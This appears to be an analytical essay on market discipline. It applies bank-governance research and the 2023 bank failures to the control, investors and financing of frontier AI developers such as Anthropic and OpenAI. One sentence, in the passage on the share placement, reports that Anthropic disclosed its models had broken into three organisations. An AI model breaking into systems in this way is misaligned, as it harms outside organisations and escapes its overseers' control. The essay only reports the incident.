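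To test whether investors influenced managers, Bliss and Flannery first asked whether managers acted differently after their group's shares or bonds had done badly. For the banking groups whose share and bond prices they had compared, they tracked 18 measures of managers' actions, such as dividend changes, share or bond issues, and hiring, and allowed up to three quarters for a response. A bank with many bad loans might cut its dividend whatever its share price did, so they also accounted for earnings, loan losses and other conditions.

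In the second step they asked whether investors welcomed the action. Suppose banks' shares rise whenever they unexpectedly cut staff. Investors seem to have had a beneficial influence if banks cut more staff after their shares have fallen, and a perverse one if they cut fewer.

Past returns on shares and bonds helped predict what managers did next for 12 of the 18 measures, but they added little to what the bank's accounts and earlier behaviour already predicted. For increases in common stock, for example, they raised the proportion of variation explained from 55% to 58%. In the second step, share prices reacted significantly to only three or four of the measures, depending on the version of the test, and bond prices to only one. Bliss and Flannery found no clear case of beneficial influence.

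Bliss and Flannery also tried a cruder test that counted only the direction of each effect. Shareholders seemed to have had a beneficial influence in 8 of 36 tests and a perverse one in 4. For bondholders the counts were 8 and 7. Chance alone would have produced one or two of each, so managers may have been reacting to something, but the tests overlap, and bondholders' influence appeared perverse almost as often as beneficial. In the published version of the study, they called day-to-day market influence "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence".

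The economist Raghuram Rajan, commenting on the study, pointed out that perfect discipline would look the same as none. Managers who knew how investors would react would avoid trouble, and prices would fall only for reasons beyond the managers' control. He added that prices should fall furthest when investors think managers can't or won't fix the problem, so the largest falls might precede the least action. Bliss and Flannery accepted that their method probably finds only the minimum influence investors have. Rajan's argument is a fair defence of market discipline, but nobody can check it because we can't observe the risks that managers decided not to take.

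Later work found that managers responded more to investors. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) compared each bank with the best-performing banks of a similar kind. A bank received a "risk signal" if its shares were much more volatile than theirs, and a second signal was based on its valuation. Managers adjusted important parts of their strategy after either signal. They probably learn more from a comparison with similar banks than from one bad quarter, which may explain the different result. However, managers who want a higher valuation won't necessarily make their bank safer, because investors may prefer a riskier one.

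### Banks with powerful shareholders

*Bank Governance, Regulation and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) examined this possibility at more than 250 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. It measured risk mainly by the z-score, a bank's average return on assets plus its capital ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its return. A bank with an average return of 1%, a capital ratio of 7% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points scores 16, so its return would have to fall 16 standard deviations below average to use up its capital. If the standard deviation doubles, the score drops to 8.

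Laeven and Levine found that banks with a large owner who had a claim on much of the profit had lower z-scores, meaning they were riskier. The usual explanation is that managers are cautious because their jobs and reputations depend on one bank, while a large owner with other investments prefers more risk and has the power to insist on it. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk only at banks with such an owner. Stricter capital rules were associated with less risk at banks with scattered shareholders but more risk at banks with a sufficiently powerful owner, perhaps because an owner who has to put up more capital seeks higher returns to compensate.

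Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, studied the share returns of large banks during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, which usually means more directors who are independent of the managers, did significantly worse and cut their lending more. They had not been less risky before the crisis, and by one measure they had been riskier. Stulz (2012) reported in a lecture that their distance to default was already lower in 2006.

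*Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, an international study covering 2004 to 2008, also found that shareholder-friendly banks were closer to insolvency. The study linked this to more volatile assets, more bad loans and less capital. The effect was stronger at large banks in countries with sound public finances, where a government rescue was more credible. This suggests shareholders were partly taking advantage of the state's implicit guarantee.

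The pressure continued after the crisis. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found that the market rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American institutions in both 2007 and 2013. Managers there who followed the share price would have had an incentive to take more risk.

### Chief executives with their own money at stake

Large personal stakes did not make bank managers careful either. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied almost a hundred American banks, where the chief executive's shares and options in 2006 were worth on average more than eight times his yearly pay. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse, both in share returns and in return on equity.

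Banks that relied more on bonuses and share options did not do worse in the crisis, although many people blamed these forms of pay. The chief executives did not sell their shares as the crisis approached, and there is no sign that they hedged against a fall, so they lost enormous sums. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives did not foresee the crisis.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) dispute this account, using data from the largest American financial institutions. They side with an earlier study by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann, who calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers through bonuses and share sales. Such payouts can leave an executive better off overall despite large paper losses when the bank fails.

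Both findings could be true, since the average chief executive in a sample of a hundred may differ from those at the two best-known failures. Staff at AI developers can also sell shares early. OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, long before the company had set a date for its listing.

### What the studies of shareholder power can prove

The crisis was a single event, and hindsight may make the losing banks look reckless. Their boards might have looked wise if house prices had not collapsed. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks whose shares had done best in 2006 did worst in the crisis. Shares in the worst-performing quarter of banks fell about 87% on average after rising about 33% in 2006, while shares in the best-performing quarter fell about 17% after rising about 8%. Beltratti and Stulz suggest that the shareholder-friendly banks had taken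 risks that the market liked, and that these led to unexpectedly large losses.

This reply excuses the banks more than it supports the case for market discipline, since it implies that investors rewarded a danger because they did not see it.

Selection is a more serious problem. Investors who like risk may buy large stakes in banks that were already risky, or ambitious banks may adopt shareholder-friendly rules to attract them. In either case, the owners would not have caused the risk. Researchers can account for a bank's size, country and balance sheet, but they can't assign owners to banks at random.

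The studies also measure different things, so they are not repeated tests of one hypothesis. A bank that belongs to one family has a very powerful owner, but its board may score badly on independence, and its chief executive may hold hardly any shares. Still, none of the studies found that more shareholder power made banks safer, and most found that it made them riskier. These findings apply to shareholders with limited liability. Many American bank shareholders before the 1930s owed a further payment if their bank failed, so they had more reason to be careful.

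### Creditors who can withdraw their money

Bondholders who dislike what a bank is doing can sell their bonds, but the bank keeps the money they lent. In a discussion of Bliss and Flannery's work, the economist Charles Calomiris noted that covenants are hard to enforce and that a bank in trouble can replace its bonds with insured deposits. Depositors have more power because they can withdraw their money. Calomiris said that before the United States had deposit insurance, a bank whose capital fell had to respond or lose its deposits.

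*The Role of Demandable Debt in Structuring Optimal Banking Arrangements* (Calomiris and Kahn, 1991) explains why a bank would borrow from depositors who can withdraw their money at any time, despite the danger of a run. The banker knows more about lending than the depositors do, but may act against their interests. The right to withdraw lets depositors force the bank to sell its assets before the banker wastes or steals them. This threat makes people willing to deposit money.

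Someone still has to watch the bank, and depositors have a reason to because the bank pays them in the order they arrive. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 million and could sell its loans today for $80 million. If all depositors shared the loss, someone with $100 in the bank would get $80 whether or not she had spent $5 checking its condition, so she would not check. If the bank pays in order of arrival, a depositor who checks and arrives early gets her full $100, or $95 after the cost of checking, and the last in line get nothing. When those who checked start to withdraw, the others learn that something is wrong.

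The same rule can also destroy a sound bank. In a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, depositors may run because they expect others to, since the bank would have to sell its loans at a loss to pay them all. Runs therefore punish some bankers who have done nothing wrong, as well as bad ones.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Two bank failures in March 2023 show how this threat works. Silicon Valley Bank served American technology companies, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its depositors had strong reason to watch it. Credit Suisse was a large Swiss bank that had suffered years of scandals.

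| | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Early public warning | Accounts for September 2022 show unrealised losses on bonds about equal to the bank's equity | In March 2021 two clients, Greensill and Archegos, collapse |
| Share price | Falls about two-thirds from its peak by the end of 2022 | Falls more than 60% during 2022 |
| Withdrawals | $42 billion on 9 March 2023, with requests for about $100 billion more the next morning | CHF 138 billion of deposits in the last quarter of 2022, then another wave in March 2023 |
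| End | Regulators close it on 10 March | UBS agrees to buy it on 19 March, with state support |
| Who lost | Shareholders and the parent company's bondholders, but no depositor | Holders of CHF 16 billion of special bonds lost everything; shareholders received about CHF 3 billion |

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Anyone who read its accounts could have seen the loss by the autumn of 2022, but most depositors stayed. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank had dropped protection against rising rates and that managers' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and returns to shareholders, but not on any measure of risk.

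The bank eventually responded to outside pressure. After the rating agency Moody's warned that it might downgrade the bank, managers sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and announced a plan to raise new capital. Advocates of market discipline would want a weak bank to do this. But depositors learned from the announcement on 8 March how bad the bank's position was, and the run began the next day. If the pressure had come a year earlier, the bank could have sold the bonds at a much smaller loss.

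Depositors at Credit Suisse acted earlier, withdrawing more than a third of the bank's deposits in late 2022 after rumours spread about its health. Credit Suisse had already begun to shrink its investment bank and raised about CHF 4 billion from shareholders, so investors did influence its managers. Then on 15 March 2023 its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, said it would not put in more money, and the shares fell sharply. The Swiss central bank offered an emergency loan of up to CHF 50 billion, which kept the bank going only until the weekend.

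Holders of Additional Tier 1 bonds had the strongest reason to watch the bank. These bonds either turn into shares or lose their value if a bank gets into serious trouble, and Credit Suisse's were the kind that lose their value. Investors saw the risk, so in June 2022 Credit Suisse had to offer 9.75% a year to sell new ones. The bank paid the interest and continued as before, and the holders could not demand their money back.

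The Swiss regulator then wrote the bonds down to zero, while shareholders, who normally lose everything first, still got something. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed. Investors in such bonds may now ask for more interest, but partly because they fear the regulator's decisions, and that part of the increase gives managers no information about their own conduct.

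At both banks, withdrawals forced a response that high interest and falling share prices had not. The withdrawals came over a few days or months, after managers had taken the risks and the easiest remedies were gone. American authorities protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, so large depositors elsewhere now have less reason to watch their banks.

### What carries over to AI developers

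The finding that shareholders may push managers towards risk should carry over to other industries, because it depends mainly on shareholders having limited liability and keeping the gains. The experience of the chief executives should carry over too, since an AI developer's founder can be as mistaken about a new system as a banker was about mortgages, however much she stands to lose.

But banks borrow far more than AI developers, relative to their value. In the earlier example of a bank with subordinated debt, a 6% fall in the value of its assets was enough to wipe out the shareholders. If a developer worth $1 trillion owes $50 billion, its shareholders bear the first 95% of any fall in its value, so they have less to gain from gambling with lenders' money. The losses they can pass on fall mainly on strangers, who have no money in the company to withdraw.

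A developer also has no deposits. Its shareholders can sell their shares but can't demand their money back, and most of its large commitments run for years. Business customers can cancel and staff can resign, but nobody needs to leave before the others to get paid. Customers might all leave after a frightening accident, but the developer could operate on its cash for months while it tried to win them back. Careful developers are therefore protected from panic, but careless ones also escape the only kind of creditor pressure that clearly worked on banks.

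Bank investors also had help from the government. Supervisors visit large banks constantly, read their internal reports and can order changes, and banks must publish accounts that investors can compare. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. No public supervisor has similar access to frontier developers, though Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit outside examiners.

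## How far shareholders can influence a frontier developer

Shareholders who think a developer is taking too much risk can vote against its managers, get an ally onto the board, withhold consent to a major decision, sell their shares, or refuse to invest more. At most listed companies the vote matters most, because shareholders elect the board and the board hires and fires the chief executive. At the frontier developers, however, outside shareholders have too few votes to choose the board.

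### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic created five classes of shares for its listing. The table follows the account in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the total on most matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
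| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the founders | A few matters only | No |

The members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each has one vote in it, so any four who agree can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's votes. Their ordinary shares give each founder another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61%, so the other shareholders combined can't pass a proposal or elect a director against their wishes. This power doesn't come from the size of the founders' investment. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

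Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. It elects four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trust can't dismiss Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it chooses most of the board, which can. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

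Founders leave Founder LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or lose their place for misconduct or other "cause", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If fewer than three founders or their successors remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The two periods total about a year and a half, although the Los Angeles Times put the total at about three years.

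Ordinary shareholders would not control the company even then, because the trust would still elect most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third would face election in any year.

Investors had more power before the listing, when a large enough majority of them could abolish the trust and remove its directors. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) called this a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* and thought it would stop the trustees from harming investors too badly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If he is right, the power to override the trust has passed from investors to the people it is supposed to oversee.

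### Votes at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it moved its business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits at a multiple of their investment. In December 2024 it proposed to remove the cap and end the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the non-profit, accepted only the removal of the cap.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if the company reached a certain value. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and staff held the remaining 47%. Later funding rounds have diluted these stakes, but the foundation still appoints every director.

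The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. At the original stakes, this required more than 49 of the 74 percentage points outside the foundation, so they could not do it without Microsoft. The foundation can also replace a removed director with anyone it chooses, and Fried and Reiter conclude that the right gives the other shareholders little power.

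The attorneys general also set conditions for the company:

- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

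If OpenAI breaks the conditions, the attorneys general can apparently intervene. This gives two state officials more formal influence over OpenAI's safety decisions than any investor has. But the conditions depend on people who know each other well, since nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Public investors could then weaken the safety committee by offering less for the shares, before they owned any.

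### Founder control and shareholder proposals

The founders of the other large developers have similar control, without a trust or foundation alongside them. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each, which give them about 51% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. SpaceX's listing also concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Shareholders can put a proposal to the annual meeting, but the company can normally ignore the result. In December 2023, a proposal for Microsoft to report on misinformation made with generative AI won about 21% of the votes. Similar proposals won less than a fifth of the votes at Meta and Alphabet in 2024. That year, proposals for more openness about the use of AI won about 37% at Apple and 43% at Netflix, neither of which has a controlling founder.

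The low totals at Meta and Alphabet understate outside investors' support. Zuckerberg holds more than 60% of Meta's votes, so if he opposes a proposal that 45% of the other votes support, the total is less than 18%. Under rules that the US securities regulator adopted in 2020, a company can drop a proposal from the ballot if it has been voted on three or more times in recent years and still falls short of 25%. At Anthropic, if the founders were opposed, reaching 25% would take almost two-thirds of everyone else's votes. In November 2025 the regulator stopped ruling on most disputes about whether a company may omit a proposal, which made it easier for companies to leave proposals out in the 2026 season.

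These proposals dealt with misinformation, jobs and the use of people's work, risks that investors already know from lawsuits and the news. None was about mass death or loss of control. Joint campaigns have had similar aims. A coalition of investors organised by the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance asked technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund set out in 2023 how it expects boards to oversee the technology. Investors can easily check whether a company has published principles, but learn little from them about how it would handle a dangerous model.

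Shareholder proposals can still identify a real danger early. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders lacked the votes to make Meta act.

### Board seats and consent rights

An investor who leads a funding round often gets a seat on the board, or an observer who can attend meetings but not vote. Neither Anthropic's share classes nor OpenAI's charter reserves a seat for outside investors. Microsoft got a board observer at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 and gave up the position in 2024.

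Private investors also commonly negotiate rights to block certain decisions, called consent rights. A venture fund might be able to stop the company from being sold, or from issuing new shares that would be repaid before the fund's own. These rights protect the fund's money and usually end when the company goes public. An investor could ask for the right to block the release of a model that had failed an outside test, but no investor in OpenAI or Anthropic is publicly known to have that right.

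Shareholders can sue directors who they think have neglected their duties, but the law gives them little help here. Both developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public mission and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware law protects a director's decision if it was informed, free of personal interest, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Fried and Reiter worry that this protection lets directors sacrifice investors' returns, and it would equally protect directors from a shareholder who thought they had been reckless.

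### Selling and refusing to invest

When a shareholder who worries about catastrophic risk sells her shares, the buyer probably worries less about it, and the company loses no money. In a 2022 paper, the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales modelled companies that harm other people and found that voting generally does more than selling to make those companies behave better. Their result depends on shareholders having votes that count, and shareholders in frontier developers mostly lack such votes.

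Investors who sell could still affect managers by lowering the value of the managers' own shares. An Anthropic founder has about 240 million shares and options, worth about $30 billion at the price of 4 December. If sales by worried investors pushed the price down by 1%, she would lose about $300 million on paper. But the founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so only about $60 million of the loss would fall on shares she meant to keep. The pledge reduces her temptation to chase profit and makes her less sensitive to a falling share price.

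Refusing to invest is a stronger threat when a developer needs cash, and SoftBank has shown that it works. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on the company removing its limit on profits, and OpenAI did so.

Removing the limit on investors' profits is the clearest case of an investor changing how a frontier developer is governed, and it probably increased investors' appetite for risk. Suppose an investor's profits are limited to $20 billion, and OpenAI can choose between a safe strategy that would bring her $20 billion and a gamble that would bring her either $50 billion or nothing with equal odds. With the limit, the gamble is worth $10 billion to her on average, so she prefers the safe strategy. Without the limit, the gamble is worth $25 billion, so she prefers the gamble.

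### The removal of Sam Altman

Investors had the least formal power, and perhaps the most influence, in November 2023. OpenAI was still under the 2019 structure, under which the non-profit's directors had no duty to make money for anyone. Investors had accepted these terms, and OpenAI had told them that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call that he was losing his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the business, heard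 about the decision only moments before the public did.

Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Its shares fell slightly and soon recovered. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led other investors in a similar campaign. OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board over the weekend, and one of them, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". A director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

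On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and now said he regretted it.

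The board gave in on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati later left and founded competing companies, neither of which has a board or trust that can overrule investors on behalf of a mission.

Investors could not have brought Altman back alone. Microsoft would have hired only two executives and perhaps a few colleagues if the staff had not threatened to leave together, and that threat was much more credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, credits Altman's return to both Microsoft and the staff. Many of the staff also shared investors' financial interest in his return, because they owned shares and Thrive was preparing to buy some of them at a valuation of about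 $86 billion.

### Whether the removal was about safety

Many accounts present the crisis as money defeating a safety-minded board, and some evidence supports this. According to reports at the time, some directors thought Altman was releasing products too quickly. He had also clashed with Toner over a research paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. After his return, some of the researchers most concerned about safety left.

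But OpenAI's board never said that it had removed Altman over a dangerous model. Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of this review, and its board had an interest in the finding. Toner and McCauley, two of the former directors, have since said that Altman withheld information from the board, some of it about safety. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

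The two explanations overlap, because a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't supervise safety either. The distinction matters more for judging investors. Because the board gave almost no reasons for removing Altman, their campaign to bring him back shows only that they would not give up a successful chief executive on the board's word. It would have shown that they put profit ahead of a known danger if the board had removed him after a failed safety test and made the failure public. Still, they began pressing for his return within about a day, before they could have found out whether the board had acted because of a danger to the public.

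Fried and Reiter argue that at both OpenAI and the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, directors whom investors couldn't remove hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop the sale of its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the dispute and then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there.

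The comparison rests on two cases, and we don't know what would have happened at OpenAI if the board had kept Altman. The safety researchers might have left anyway. The board might also have succeeded in removing him if it had warned Microsoft, explained itself to the staff and had a permanent successor ready.

Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trust's directors tried to act against the founders. The prospectus can't settle this, because the directors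 would need employees to stay, and many employees now own valuable shares.

### Investors who want more caution

Rules that stop investors from pushing a developer to hurry also stop them from pushing it to slow down. If four of Anthropic's founders decided to drop its voluntary 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, a pension fund that wanted to keep the wait could not use its votes to stop them and would depend on the trust's directors to object.

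Whether these rules make people safer depends on whether insiders are more careful than investors. The studies of banks suggest that powerful shareholders usually want more risk, which is a reason to protect a careful board from them. But founders can change their minds, and they have their own reasons to hurry. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX the voting rules protect only the founders' judgment, because no other body has the job of putting safety first. Fried and Reiter also expect companies without a protected safety mission to take up profitable projects that a careful company abandons.

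A developer could give investors the power to demand caution but not to force a launch. OpenAI's safety committee, similarly, can stop a release but can't order one. The developer could let a minority of shareholders demand an outside safety audit or block the weakening of a published safety policy. But some of the largest shareholders are also competitors. Alphabet, for instance, could use such a right to hold Anthropic back.

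## Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and the other strategic partners

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's issued shares, but none of those shares carry votes. The two companies also supply much of Anthropic's computing power and sell its models to their own customers, so they could hurt it more than any voting shareholder could. Whether they would use this leverage to make Anthropic more careful depends partly on how they earn money from the company.

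### What the partners invest and what they sell

The table covers the five largest partners of the two independent developers. The figures for Anthropic's minimum spending with each cloud company come from its prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Microsoft and Nvidia made their first promises to Anthropic in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

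| Partner | Money for OpenAI | Money for Anthropic | What it sells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $13 billion | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025 | Cloud computing: $250 billion to OpenAI, at least $44.9 billion to Anthropic |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025 | AI chips, directly and through cloud companies |
| SoftBank | $64.6 billion | None known | Data-centre sites and energy for OpenAI |
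| Amazon | $50 billion promised, most of it conditional | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more | Cloud computing and its own chips: about $138 billion to OpenAI, at least $110 billion to Anthropic |
| Google | None | Enough for 13.7% of the shares after the listing | Cloud computing and its own chips: at least $114.5 billion to Anthropic, and some capacity to OpenAI |

Press reports put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at between 9% and 24%. Bloomberg's figure of about 9% counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives 14.7% of the issued shares, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes, which an ownership cap currently prevents. At 14.7%, a $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake.

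The cloud companies' third source of income is reselling the models. Customers can buy access to Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. In 2025 the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

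SoftBank sells OpenAI much less than the others do, so its gains depend mostly on the value of its stake. Its incentives are closer to those of an ordinary shareholder who has borrowed heavily to invest.

### How a supplier gains from speed

In the earlier example, a faster release added 5% to the value of a $1,000 billion developer, and shareholders gained on average if the added chance of disaster was below 4.8%. Suppose a partner owns a tenth of that developer and expects to make $50 billion in profit by selling it computing power. If all goes well, the faster release adds $5 billion to the value of the partner's stake. It also attracts customers, so the developer buys more computing power and the partner makes another $20 billion in profit.

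The partner therefore gains $25 billion if all goes well and loses $150 billion in a disaster. It comes out ahead on average if the chance of disaster is below 25/175, or 14.3%. That is three times the risk a shareholder who sells nothing to the developer would accept.

A large partner also has other businesses to protect. If the disaster cut its value by another $300 billion, because customers left or governments restricted AI, its threshold would fall to about 5%. Amazon was worth about $2.8 trillion in November, so it would lose just over a tenth of its value. A partner with a large business outside AI may therefore be about as cautious as an ordinary shareholder, but still far less cautious than society's threshold of 0.45% requires.

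Nvidia's incentives are less clear. It has reason to be cautious because it would lose more than almost any other company if a disaster led governments to restrict AI. But it sells chips to nearly every developer, so it also gains when they race one another.

### Anthropic's commitments and the share placement

Anthropic has agreed to $895 billion of purchases and leases running to 2045. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* lists at least $269.4 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, $161 billion for equipment involving the chip designer Broadcom, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX and more than $20 billion for AMD chips. Most of the money is due even if Anthropic doesn't need the computing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that in a September draft of the prospectus, when the total was $518 billion, Anthropic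 wrote that about 80% was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of usage.

Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about one and a half times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026, so the company has to keep increasing its revenue to pay its bills.

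These contracts make some kinds of caution expensive. If Anthropic left all that capacity idle for six weeks, it would still owe about $12 billion. Pausing training would waste much less, because customers have wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, and it could use the chips to serve them. Withdrawing a popular model would cost more than pausing training, because Anthropic would lose the revenue and still have to pay for the capacity.

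In November seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*, Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory-chip maker Micron $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, $500 million. Google's purchase came out of money it had already promised, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*.

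All seven paid the same price as the public and received shares without votes. They invested less than four months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. They had the chance to ask for safety commitments in return, because they were buying almost a quarter of the shares sold, but there is no public sign that any of them did.

Strategic partners can bargain hard. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at more than $800 billion. Amazon therefore got more than twice the stake that those investors would have received for the same money. Anthropic urgently needed computing capacity, which probably explains the discount. Amazon seems to have used its bargaining power to get cheaper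 shares, and any safety concessions it also won are not public.

### One circular flow of money

Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is a good example because much of it is public. On 26 October 2026 the partners announced a $63 billion deal, described in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. An earlier agreement, from March, lets Anthropic raise up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover eligible lease payments. If payments under the October deal qualify, the money moves like this:

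1. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company.
2. The new company uses the money to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic. Suppose the rent is $1 billion a quarter.
4. Anthropic gets $1 billion from Broadcom by issuing it a convertible note.
5. Anthropic pays the rent, and the new company uses it to repay its financiers.

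Broadcom's money has gone to the financiers who paid for its chips, leaving Broadcom with a claim on Anthropic. In effect, Broadcom has sold some of the chips on credit. If Anthropic does well, Broadcom earns interest or valuable shares on top of its profit from the sale.

Broadcom also bears much of the loss if Anthropic can't pay. It has promised to cover any gap between the equipment's resale price and 72.5% of the amount still outstanding. If Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the financiers would lose $16.5 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability under this promise is about $43 billion, and the notes and shares it holds might also be worthless.

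So Broadcom has good reason to watch Anthropic, but the contract gives it reason to watch revenue. The notes normally pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic almost $1.7 billion more a year, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth about $49 billion. Anthropic would face the same penalty if it missed the conditions because it held back a model for safety reasons.

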